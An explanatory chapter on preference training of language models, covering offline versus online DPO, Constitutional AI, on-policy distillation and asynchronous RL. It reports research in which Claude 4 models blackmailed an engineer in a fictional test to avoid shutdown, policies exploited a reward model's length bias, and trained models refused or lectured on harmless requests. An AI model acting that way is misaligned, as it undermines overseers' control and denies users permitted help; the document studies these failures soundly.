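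The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, yet did no better than chance at ranking the stored pairs, which the offline policies ranked correctly 60% to 70% of the time. This makes sense once the policy has changed, because the May assistant no longer needs to rank two March replies. Tang and colleagues used old and fairly small models, mostly with 770 million parameters. The gap in response quality between online and offline policies narrowed only slowly as they tested models of up to 11 billion parameters, which is some evidence that it isn't peculiar to small models.

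### Responses that the offline policy drifts into

Coverage can still matter despite the result of the shuffling experiment, which tested only whether the data contained what an online policy had written. An offline policy can drift towards entirely different responses, a danger that Song and colleagues analyse.

In their central example, two responses make up all of the starting model's output and all of the data, and a third appears in neither. Suppose DPO learns implied scores for the first two that are both too low by 0.05. The gap between them is still correct, so the error doesn't change the loss. With β at 0.1, each response gets e^(−0.5), or 61%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 39% goes to the third response, whatever it is. A language model gives every possible response at least a tiny starting probability, but a response rare enough to be missing from the data poses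 much the same risk.

Online training guards against this by estimating the KL penalty from the current policy's own samples. The third response would appear in those samples, and the penalty would rise sharply. DPO's version of the penalty applies only at the stored responses. Song and colleagues prove that if a reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the best policy under the online penalty can't move more than 2R/β nats from its starting point. DPO has no such limit. The guarantee is loose, allowing 20 nats when R is 1 and β is 0.1, but it rules out the unlimited drift in the example.

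This suggests a cheap repair, which Song and colleagues tested. Their method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the old pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on new responses that nobody labels or scores. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model won 50.5% of comparisons with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and its KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats. A 1.4-billion-parameter model improved from 42.2% to 46.4%. So new responses can help even without any judgment of their quality, just by revealing where the policy has gone. Standard reinforcement learning with a reward model still did better than HyPO, which leaves part of the gap unexplained. (Other methods reweight the stored pairs to correct for drift.)

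### What a separate reward model adds

Swamy and colleagues look for the rest of the explanation in the reward model. They also trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and kept the online and offline methods as alike as they could. They trained the reward model from the same checkpoint as the policy and on the same pairs, and used DPO to train the policy in both cases. For the online version, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and they used DPO to train on that pair. With the same number of updates, this worked better than DPO on the original pairs. It also improved a policy that had already finished DPO on those pairs, without new human labels.

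Their explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. Fitting a reward model finds a fairly simple rule for telling good summaries from bad ones, and the later training considers only policies that are best under some simple rule. DPO has to search among all policies, including many that fit the stored pairs through complicated rules but write badly. The theorem fails because networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even though the two kinds of model could in principle express the same scores.

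Several results fit this account. Reward models ranked held-out pairs more accurately than policies trained on the same data. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of equal size, which suggests the rule it has to learn is simple. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training made almost no difference, so the extra samples don't seem to help merely by making the optimisation easier.

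Swamy and colleagues also predicted where the online advantage would vanish. The advantage shrank to about one percentage point when they asked for two-word summaries, which made writing hardly more complex than judging. It disappeared when they scored summaries by word overlap with a particular human-written summary, so that judging required knowing that summary.

These tests are less decisive than they look. Stored pairs can cover a far larger share of possible two-word summaries than of full-length ones, so the coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap for two-word summaries. In the overlap test, a reward model without access to the human summary for a new post would score candidates inaccurately, so training against it should help little. Swamy and colleagues describe their account as the one with the least evidence against it, and accept that coverage contributes.

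If the reward model is what matters, it should help even without new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested this. They fitted a separate preference model to the stored pairs and used its predictions to soften the labels on those same pairs. The training target for the preferred response becomes

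target = α + (1 − α) × predicted preference probability

where α sets how much weight the original label keeps. If the preference model gives the staff's choice a 73% chance and α is 0.5, the target is 86.5% instead of 100%. A pair that the model considers close then exerts a weaker push, and there is once again a point at which the gap is wide enough.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method, DP3O, with ordinary DPO and with iterative DPO. Iterative DPO ran in three rounds, each using a third of the prompts. In each round the policy wrote eight new responses per prompt, the preference model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. A gold reward model judged the results. They also repeated the experiment after flipping some of the original labels at random. The table gives average win rates in per cent, against the starting model and against the preferred responses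 in the data.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

With clean labels, DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative training. It took 1.55 hours, against 2.67 for the iterative method and 0.92 for DPO. The paper's abstract describes the result as comparable to iterative DPO, which is generous for this experiment. Still, half the gap is a lot to recover without generating new responses, and it supports the view that a separately fitted preference model captures information in the pairs that DPO misses. The remaining gap is consistent with new responses providing a benefit of their own.

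The bottom row shows that fresh responses are not always an improvement. When 45% of the labels were wrong, the preference model was close to useless, and each new round of responses it labelled made the policy worse. Training on the old pairs did less damage because it used their labels directly, poor as they were, instead of relying on the preference model to extend them to new text.

### How often to renew the responses

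Online training usually renews the responses at every update, which takes a lot of compute. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the benefit remains when responses are renewed less often. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a separate copy of the model wrote the responses. In offline DPO the copy never changed, so all the pairs came from the starting model. The other DPO runs updated the copy every 100, 10, 5 or 1 training steps. The paper also tested GRPO, a common form of the group-relative training described earlier, with responses renewed at every step.

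One set of runs used mathematics problems and checked the answers automatically. The other used ordinary user requests and ranked the responses with Athene-RM-8B, a publicly available reward model. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges responses to open-ended requests. All figures are percentages.

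| Training | Steps between renewals | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO | never renewed | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | unstable |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO | 5 | not run | 78.7 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 |

On mathematics, occasional renewal worked as well as constant renewal. The renewed runs differed by no more than the standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points, while offline DPO scored 5.2 points lower than the run with renewal every 100 steps. Results were similar on two other sets of problems. On the larger one, taken from the training source, offline DPO scored 36.4%, and the renewed runs scored between 38.8% and 39.6%. The standard errors cover repeated sampling of answers but not repeated training, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

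For user requests, the offline run was nearly 30 points behind. Training here was unstable with 100 steps between renewals, perhaps partly because the researchers used only 1,000 prompts, which the policy worked through in 32 steps. A safe interval on one task may be far too long on another. Renewing only at intervals saves time, because many machines can write responses in parallel without waiting for the latest weights.

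All the instruction-following runs used the same fixed reward model, which also ranked the offline pairs, so the improvement over offline DPO came from the new responses. This differs from the puzzle above because the reward model, Athene-RM-8B, was trained on other data. Its scores for new responses therefore gave the policy information that the offline pairs lacked. The result shows the value of continuing to consult a good fixed reward model, but it is weaker evidence about one trained only on the stored pairs.

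Lanchantin and colleagues also used the same reward model to choose which checkpoint of each run to evaluate. They picked the one with the highest average score on 470 held-out prompts, after adjusting for length because the policies had begun to exploit the reward model's bias toward long answers. GPT-4 then judged the chosen checkpoints, so the win rates don't depend on the reward model's scores alone. But if GPT-4 and the reward model overrate the same things, neither the selection nor the evaluation would reveal it. The win rates may also overstate the improvement. The policy that scored 83.1% on AlpacaEval, trained only on user requests, fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on Math500. A policy trained on both math and user requests avoided this drop, scoring 57.3% on Math500 while still improving clearly on user requests.

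Renewal caused its own problems. On mathematics, the renewed policies came to choose from a much narrower range of next words during training, and attempts to prevent this had mixed success. In some runs the answers suddenly became very short and accuracy fell, especially when the researchers left the reference model for the KL penalty unchanged. But the probability of the preferred responses did not fall much in the online and semi-online mathematics runs, and adding a term to support it, a common remedy for likelihood displacement, did not help there.

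### When a fixed dataset is enough

Stored pairs work best when the trained model stays close to the model that generated them. Swamy and colleagues generated all their pairs with the starting model and had GPT-4o label them. A round of online training from that model did no better than offline DPO, because it amounted to relabelling similar responses with a weaker judge. But after DPO had changed the policy, a further round with new responses helped. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline pairs also came from the starting model, and those runs improved on it substantially before falling behind. A developer who wants only a modest correction and checks the results early may not need a second batch of pairs.

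Having few labels is not by itself a reason to prefer offline training. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of their data, the online advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points. Unreliable labels are a better reason, given how badly iterative DPO did in the experiments with flipped labels. Before choosing, the shop could fit a reward model to some of the March pairs and test it on the rest. If it ranks them little better than chance, using it to label May replies will probably do more harm than good.

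A fixed dataset also works better when outputs are short or tightly constrained, since the policy can drift in fewer ways, and when the two responses in each pair clearly differ. If most of the shop's pairs contrast two polite refusals of the same refund request, DPO may teach the assistant to grant the refund.

Many developers reuse public preference pairs instead of collecting pairs for their own model. UltraFeedback, one of the most popular sets, contains responses from a variety of language models with scores from GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues report that DPO on UltraFeedback raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 8.4% to 15.1% for Mistral-7B and from 6.2% to 18.2% for Llama-3-8B. Both models had previously learned only to imitate example conversations, so old pairs written by other models can teach a model a good deal. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,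 fell from 28.1% to 21.8% for Mistral-7B and from 46.3% to 38.7% for Llama-3-8B.

The same pairs helped less when a model's developers had already aligned it. When Song and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO, its AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 26.0% to 28.4%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, fell from 8.10 to 7.75 out of 10. With HyPO's penalty on new, unlabelled responses, the win rate reached 30.7% and the MT-Bench score was 8.09. Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers, which may partly explain the smaller gain, so the comparison with the less developed models is only suggestive.

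Public preference pairs probably become less useful as models improve, but these experiments don't establish how quickly. They do show that a dataset's success with one model is weak evidence that it will work with the next. Razin and colleagues' similarity score depends on the model's internal representations as well as the text, so training on the same pair may be harmless for one model but lower the preferred response's probability in another. Developers who reuse public pairs should recompute the score for the new model before training, then test the trained model on skills the pairs don't cover, such as arithmetic.

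## Training on data generated from a constitution

Preference pairs record choices between particular responses. With a constitution, people exercise their judgment earlier, by writing the rules that a language model will apply. Developers can then generate new feedback at any time, but each batch still reflects one model's interpretation of one version of the constitution.

### Constitutional AI step by step

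Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels about harm. They started with a language model that they had trained on human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and wrote 16 principles for criticising and revising its responses. The first stage produced example answers:

1. They gave the model a prompt designed to draw out a harmful response, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi.
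2. They picked a principle at random and asked the model to criticise its own response by that principle.
3. They asked the model to rewrite the response to remove the fault.
4. They repeated the critique and revision until they had four revisions for each prompt.
5. They trained a new copy of the underlying language model to imitate the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

About 183,000 prompts gave roughly 730,000 revisions. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, even though the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, skipping the critique did not noticeably change how harmless the revisions were.

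In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. Another language model, the feedback model, answered a multiple-choice question about which response better fitted a randomly chosen principle. Bai and colleagues stored the probability it gave to each option, so narrow preferences counted for less than clear ones. They fitted a reward model, which they call a preference model, to these 183,000 machine labels about harm and 135,000 human labels about helpfulness. They then trained the policy against this reward model with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy as more harmless than policies trained on human labels about harm.

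### Three judgments that stop changing

The stored answers and labels depend on the model that produced them. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at identifying harm, so a newer model may choose differently between the same two responses. The labels can therefore go out of date even if the principles haven't changed.

The preference model is also frozen, and it was trained on responses written before reinforcement learning began. Bai and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the same model that had written those responses. They suspected this would help because the policy's responses would then resemble the preference model's training data, "at least during early phases of RL".

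The version of the constitution is also fixed. It shaped the revisions and the labels, and the labels shaped the preference model, so editing the constitution later changes none of them.

Bai and colleagues found that when training against the preference model went on too long, some policies became too harsh with people who sent harmful prompts. Others added boilerplate to most of their responses, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea and then assured the user of their own worth. The boilerplate likely appeared because the better response in the stored pairs was often the warmer one, and the preference model kept rewarding warmth where it added nothing.

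They tried several remedies and judged most of them by reading the results. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, used many principles instead of one, and made the labels less extreme. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% worked best. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% label corresponds to a score difference of ln(99), or about 4.6, and a 60% label to only 0.41. The limit therefore reduces how much the policy can gain from extreme responses.

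They also proposed repeated rounds, which they left for future work, in which the feedback model would label the current policy's responses and developers would update the preference model on the new labels. Their earlier work had found such rounds valuable with human labels, and machine labels would let developers automate them fully. Repeated rounds would keep the preference model trained on the policy's current responses, but they would also repeat any consistent error in the feedback model, and the constitution would stay the same until somebody edited it.

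### Situations that only the trained model reaches

One weakness of imitating stored answers is that they don't show how to correct mistakes they never contain. Suppose a model with the shop's rules in its prompt writes 5,000 example conversations to train an assistant. The model never promises a refund that the rules forbid, so no conversation shows how to withdraw such a promise. If the trained assistant makes that mistake, the rest of the conversation is unlike anything in its training data.

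Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how costly this can be. Let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert at any one step, measured in situations that the expert reaches. Over T steps, with each step costing at most 1,

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T² × ε

The square arises because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps that the mistake can spoil. Suppose the assistant has a 1% chance of a mistake on each turn of a familiar conversation, and that after one mistake it gets every later turn wrong. It then makes an average of 0.53 mistakes in 10 turns, 1.97 in 20 and 7.2 in 40, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. An assistant that recovered immediately after each mistake would average 0.1,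 0.2 and 0.4.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), gets the expert to label the situations that the learner reaches:

1. Train the learner to imitate the expert's own behaviour.
2. Run the learner and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and retrain.
5. Repeat, then keep the learner that does best on a validation test.

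The extra cost is then about u × T × ε, plus a constant, where ε is the error in situations the learners reached and u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert would correct a wrong promise on the next turn, u is small and the total grows only in proportion to length. If the assistant has already paid out money that the shop can't recover, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. The proof also assumes a well-behaved training problem, which neural networks don't generally provide. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger still outperformed earlier methods.

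For a language model, a step can be a single token, and the situation is all the text so far. The bound then overstates the danger, since most departures from the expert's wording are harmless. But in long conversations and tasks with many actions, one bad step has more time to cause others.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained to adopt a persona would return to it after an out-of-character reply. The researchers gave three small open models 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones. A stronger model with a constitution in its prompt wrote the preferred responses, the small model wrote the rejected ones, and DPO trained the small model on the pairs. The original model, which had no persona training, then wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model continued from there. A classifier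 identified the intended persona with F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.84.

Maiya and colleagues then had each newly trained checkpoint write 12,000 transcripts, in which it described its own character or talked with itself. Training on these raised the scores to between 0.86 and 0.95. The transcripts were both more recent than the earlier data and a different kind of data, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the improvement.

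### A teacher that scores the student's own text

On-policy distillation applies the idea behind DAgger to language models, and Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* credits DAgger as an inspiration. To train on a constitution this way, developers usually make the teacher a frozen copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt. The student is the model being trained, without the constitution in its prompt.

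1. The student writes a response.
2. The teacher reads the constitution, the prompt and the student's text, and computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. Each token gets a score of ln(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The average score is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so it is highest when the two match.

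Suppose a customer wants to return something bought 20 days ago, and the limit is 14 days. The student starts its reply with "Yes". It gave that word a probability of 60%, and the teacher gives it 5%, so the score is ln(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5. After "Yes", both models may give the same probability to "we can refund that", so those words score 0. Thinking Machines show the same pattern on a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher penalised the phrases that led the student to the wrong final answer, but not the answer itself, which was predictable from them.

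This puts the penalty where the mistake began, but it doesn't ensure that the student learns to recover. If the teacher would continue from the forbidden promise without correcting it, its scores won't teach the student to correct it either. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that the teacher's supervision becomes less reliable further along the student's text. DAgger relies on an expert that can choose the right action after the learner's mistakes, and a prompted language model may not be able to do that.

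In on-policy distillation, the student has to write a response before the teacher can score it, so Thinking Machines began with ordinary imitation and used this method afterwards. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) found that training on the teacher's text converged faster, which is another reason to start with stored answers.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compares the two kinds of text fairly directly, using the same safety-trained teacher and the same student. Scoring the student's text made the student more resistant to attacks than training it on the teacher's text. Training on the teacher's text could even leave the student less resistant than standard safety training.

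*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a written safety policy in place of a constitution. The table gives its results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent. The rate of harmful responses is an average over four tests. XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous, and higher is better. Capability is an average over three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

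| Method | Harmful responses | XSTest | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt, no training | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| Imitation of stored answers | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

On-policy distillation also beat imitation on all three measures for the other two models tested. But a stronger model had written the stored answers, whereas the on-policy teacher was a copy of the student, so imitating another model's style may account for some of the lost capability. Wu and colleagues also chose prompts on which the policy changed the model's behaviour most, so the two methods differed in more than the source of the text.

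A teacher prompted with a constitution can behave badly. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Its safety score on one benchmark rose from 69% to 99%. On another benchmark, its responses beat the original model's for helpfulness only 25% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. When asked about training circus elephants, the original model described the methods and the ethical objections, while the trained model began by declining to help.

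Wen and colleagues found that adding the constitution to the prompt made the teacher's responses shorter and more cautious. Training then exaggerated this, because the scores heavily penalise anything the teacher would seldom write. To fix this, they first fine-tuned the teacher on a mixture of constitution-guided answers and answers that kept more detail, which improved both safety and helpfulness more than the methods they compared it with. Refusals rose much less in Wu and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the problem depends on the model and the policy, so developers should read the prompted teacher's responses before training on its scores. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) warns that if the teacher's prompt gets the user's intent wrong, training can teach the student the wrong safety boundary.

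Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026) used a constitution to make four models moderately cautious with money. For example, the models should take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. Each model wrote about open-ended decisions, and a frozen copy of it, given the constitution, scored the text. Other versions learned from stored answers or preference pairs about choices from a menu.

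When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the questions, the best constitution-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time. Versions trained on stored data did so 46% to 57% of the time. But on two Gemma models, the stored data worked as well or better. The training sets also covered different material, so the gap on Qwen can't be attributed to on-policy text alone. In a separate test, all four constitution-trained models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which the researchers had not intended.

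### Training Claude on reasons as well as actions

Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models, published in 2026, describes how Claude should behave and explains why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe some of the training Anthropic bases on this constitution. They wanted to fix a failure in Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down.

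The researchers mainly blame gaps in the training data. Almost all of Claude 4's alignment data consisted of chat, with no examples of the model using tools to act on its own. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. The labels may still have been right for chat, but they were of little use for training the model to use tools on its own. The preference model had a similar problem. Using it to choose training examples for these tool-use scenarios gave worse results than using a prompted language model. The researchers think the preference model was poorly calibrated for this setting.

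Kutasov and colleagues compared several sets of stored answers by training Claude Sonnet 4 on each. The table shows how often each resulting model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, keeping only good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, answered under extra ethical instructions | 30 million | 3% |
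| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the third and fourth rows, the researchers put instructions about ethics in the prompt while the model wrote its answers, then removed the instructions before training. The model also behaved well in examples it wrote without these instructions, but it explained its reasons less often. Examples of good behaviour therefore helped much more when they included good reasons.

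The advice data differed most from the tests, because a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Claude produced this data by writing a scenario from one section of the constitution, improving the scenario, drafting an answer, and rewriting the answer using that section. Without the rewrite, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, so nearly all the benefit depended on a step that used the exact text of the constitution.

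These results show that imitating stored answers can work very well, despite the worst-case bound. This may be partly because the tests depend largely on a single choice, whether to take the harmful option, which leaves less room for errors to accumulate. Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare imitation with on-policy distillation, so imitating stored answers may not be the best way to use a constitution.

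They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Although this material contained no example conversations, training on it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on a smaller class of Claude model.

It is still unclear how far such training generalises. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on such dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate automated audits. The advice data is an encouraging exception, but the researchers tested it on older models and a limited set of situations.

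### When a rule is relaxed

Fresh responses don't help if their labels follow an outdated rule. Suppose the shop extends its refund limit from 14 days to 30. Of its 5,000 example replies, 1,000 refuse refunds on purchases between 15 and 30 days old. Only those need to change, because refunds within 14 days and refusals after 30 days are still correct.

The shop writes 500 new replies granting such refunds but leaves the 1,000 old refusals in the data. Customers' messages contain nothing that distinguishes the newer examples from the older ones, so a model that imitates the data perfectly would grant 500 out of 1,500 requests, or 33%. Reaching 95% would take 19,000 new replies. Deleting the old refusals would raise the rate to 100% with very little work.

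With preference pairs, the outcome depends much more on which rule has the majority. If 1,000 old pairs favour refusing and 500 new ones favour granting, the fitted reward model scores granting ln(1,000/500), or 0.69, below refusing. If the starting policy grants half of requests and refuses the rest, and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.1, the trained policy would grant only about 0.1% of requests. With 2,000 new pairs instead of 500, it would grant 99.9%.

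Even if the data is perfectly cleaned, the starting model can retain traces of the old rule. Suppose that model grants 2% of these requests, and a corrected reward model scores granting 1 point higher than refusing. With a penalty of strength 0.5 for moving away from the starting model, the trained policy grants only 13%. At strength 0.1, it grants 99.8%. The shop should test these requests separately, since an assistant that refused everyone would get a perfect score on a test that only counts forbidden refunds.

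In *Constitutional AI*, the comparison policy trained on human labels also used a preference model fitted to labels from an earlier project. Anthropic had asked crowdworkers on that project simply to choose the more harmless response, which probably favoured evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the 2022 evaluations, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objection when both were equally harmless.

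That policy's harmlessness ratings fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive, which the old labels rewarded but the new instructions penalised. They didn't test this by retraining it on new labels, and they had also changed the company that supplied the crowdworkers. The new instructions probably also made Constitutional AI look better by comparison, since avoiding evasive replies was one of its aims.

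### Ways to apply a new rule

When a constitution changes, the most direct approach is to regenerate the affected answers. A developer who recorded which section each answer came from can find many of these quickly. A language model with the new constitution in its prompt can then check the rest. This check is useful because a changed rule may also have influenced answers written for other rules.

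Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, makes old rules easier to find in the training data. A model with the relevant safety rules in its prompt writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers remove the rules from the prompt and train on the rest, so the model learns to recall the rules when it reasons. If the rules change, developers can search the stored reasoning for references to the old version. But the model has learned that version too, so they must also retrain it. Wu and colleagues note that training only on the new data risks making the model forget other things, while retraining from the beginning is expensive.

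An answer that stays the same under a new constitution may also teach the model something different. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on documents discussing a written specification before their usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification they learned first. A refusal on day 40 fits both of the shop's limits, but what the model learns from it may depend on the reason it was taught for having a limit.

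Rule-based rewards, another OpenAI method, avoid storing full answers. Developers break a policy into simple statements about a response, such as whether it refuses or lectures the user. A language model checks each statement, and a formula combines the results into a reward. When the policy changes, developers edit the statements or the formula and run reinforcement learning again. On-policy distillation is similarly easy to update because the developer replaces the constitution in the teacher's prompt and resumes training. With both methods, the deployed model follows the old rule until the new training finishes.

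A classifier that reads the policy each time it runs has no such delay. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released with open weights in 2025, take a written policy and a piece of content and judge whether the content complies. The shop could change 14 days to 30 in the policy text, and the next judgment would use the new limit. But if the assistant still refuses on day 20, the classifier can only flag the mistake, and something else has to write a better reply.

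The shop could instead put the current rules in the assistant's prompt. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, this reduced harmful responses on every model tested, but less than training did. It also made the models refuse more harmless requests. These were fairly small, older models and the tests included deliberate attacks, so a stronger model might follow a short refund rule reliably. But if the model's training data still contains the old refusals, the prompt will conflict with the training, so the shop should test the assistant on purchases from days 15 to 30 before relying on the prompt.

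## Correcting for drift without new labels

New labels cost money and take time, so developers often try to correct for drift with existing data. Their main tool is the importance weight, which is a response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Some developers use it to learn from responses written a few updates ago, and others use it to refit a reward model to old preference pairs. The evidence is much stronger for learning from old responses than for refitting the reward model.

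### Why old responses bias an update

In the simplest form of online training, the model writes a batch of responses, a judge scores them, and training updates the model before it writes any more. Many machines sit idle waiting for the next step. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AReaL* that a batch also isn't complete until its longest response is, and a reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens for one problem. Asynchronous training removes the wait by having some machines keep writing responses with a recent copy of the model while others train on the responses that have already arrived. By the time training uses a response, the model has changed since writing it.

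Each response's score may still be right, but the batch contains responses in the wrong proportions. Suppose an older copy of the shop's assistant apologised in 60% of replies and the current one apologises in 30%. Apologies then make up twice as much of the batch as they should, so the average update suits the older copy better than the current one. Weighting each apology by 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 and every other reply by 0.70/0.40 = 1.75 removes this bias.

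Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, applies the weight to single tokens and calls it the ratio, u. For each token, training tries to increase

min(u × A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is the token's advantage, and clip replaces any value outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. For example, ε might be 0.2, and the older copy might have given a probability of 10% to a token with an advantage of 1. Raising that probability to 12% raises the expression from 1 to 1.2. Raising it further doesn't change the expression, so training on this token stops increasing its probability. For a token with the same starting probability but an advantage of −1, training stops lowering the probability once it has fallen to 8%. If the probability of the token with an advantage of 1 has instead dropped to 5%, the minimum selects the unclipped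 value of 0.5, and training can still raise the probability. Clipping therefore stops a batch from moving the model too far in the direction that the batch favours.

The ratio corrects only part of the mismatch, because the older copy also wrote the text before each token. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens so far, but such products soon become very large. PPO uses each token's ratio alone, which leaves some bias in the updates but prevents a few responses from dominating them.

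Clipping causes a problem of its own when responses are old. Suppose other updates have already raised the good token from 10% to 15% by the time its response arrives. The ratio is 1.5, outside the permitted range, so the token contributes nothing. Fu and colleagues add that centring the range on an old copy holds the model close to a version that was worse. They adapted a remedy from earlier work on games, which uses two ratios:

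(recent / old) × min(v × A, clip(v, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

"Old" is the token's probability under the copy of the model that generated it, "recent" is its probability just before the current training step, and v is its present probability divided by the recent one. In the example, the first factor is 1.5 and v starts at 1, so training can raise the token's probability from 15% to 18% before clipping stops the increase.

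### How old a response can be

Researchers first measured how much old responses harm RLHF on small models. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise Reddit posts against a fixed reward model. They had the policy write between 1 and 64 batches at once, then trained on them one after another, so the later batches were increasingly out of date. PPO did almost as well with two batches as with one, but its win rate fell as the number grew. Online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to new responses, was the most robust to old responses and the only method to learn a reasonable amount with 64 batches. Increasing the size of the policy reduced the harm from old responses, but increasing the size of the reward model did not.

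Noukhovitch and colleagues found no measurable harm from a delay of one step. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with online DPO, and the synchronous and asynchronous versions both won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, but the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On school mathematics problems, the synchronous version scored 52.2% and took 218 minutes to train, while the asynchronous version scored 52.6% and took 129 minutes.

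Reasoning models write much longer responses, which made longer delays attractive. AReaL limits the delay by capping the number of outstanding responses. With batches of 1,000 responses and a limit of 4, the system can have requested at most 15,000 responses after ten updates. Training has used 10,000 of them by then, which leaves at most one batch to use next and four more in the queue.

Responses can still differ in age under such a limit. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) splits a response's age into the lag that builds up while the model writes it and the wait between completion and training. Some systems, including AReaL, load new weights in the middle of a response. If version 10 writes the first half, version 12 writes the second half, and training uses the response at version 15, the average token is 4 updates old, with 1 from the lag during writing and 3 from the wait. According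 to the paper, its own threshold of eight controls outstanding work and is not a strict upper bound on age.

Fu and colleagues tested different limits with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives percentage accuracy on AIME 2024, a small set of hard competition problems, and on Math500. Synchronous training scored 42.0% and 89.2%, respectively.

| Maximum age in updates | AIME, ordinary PPO | AIME, two ratios | Math500, ordinary PPO | Math500, two ratios |
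|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

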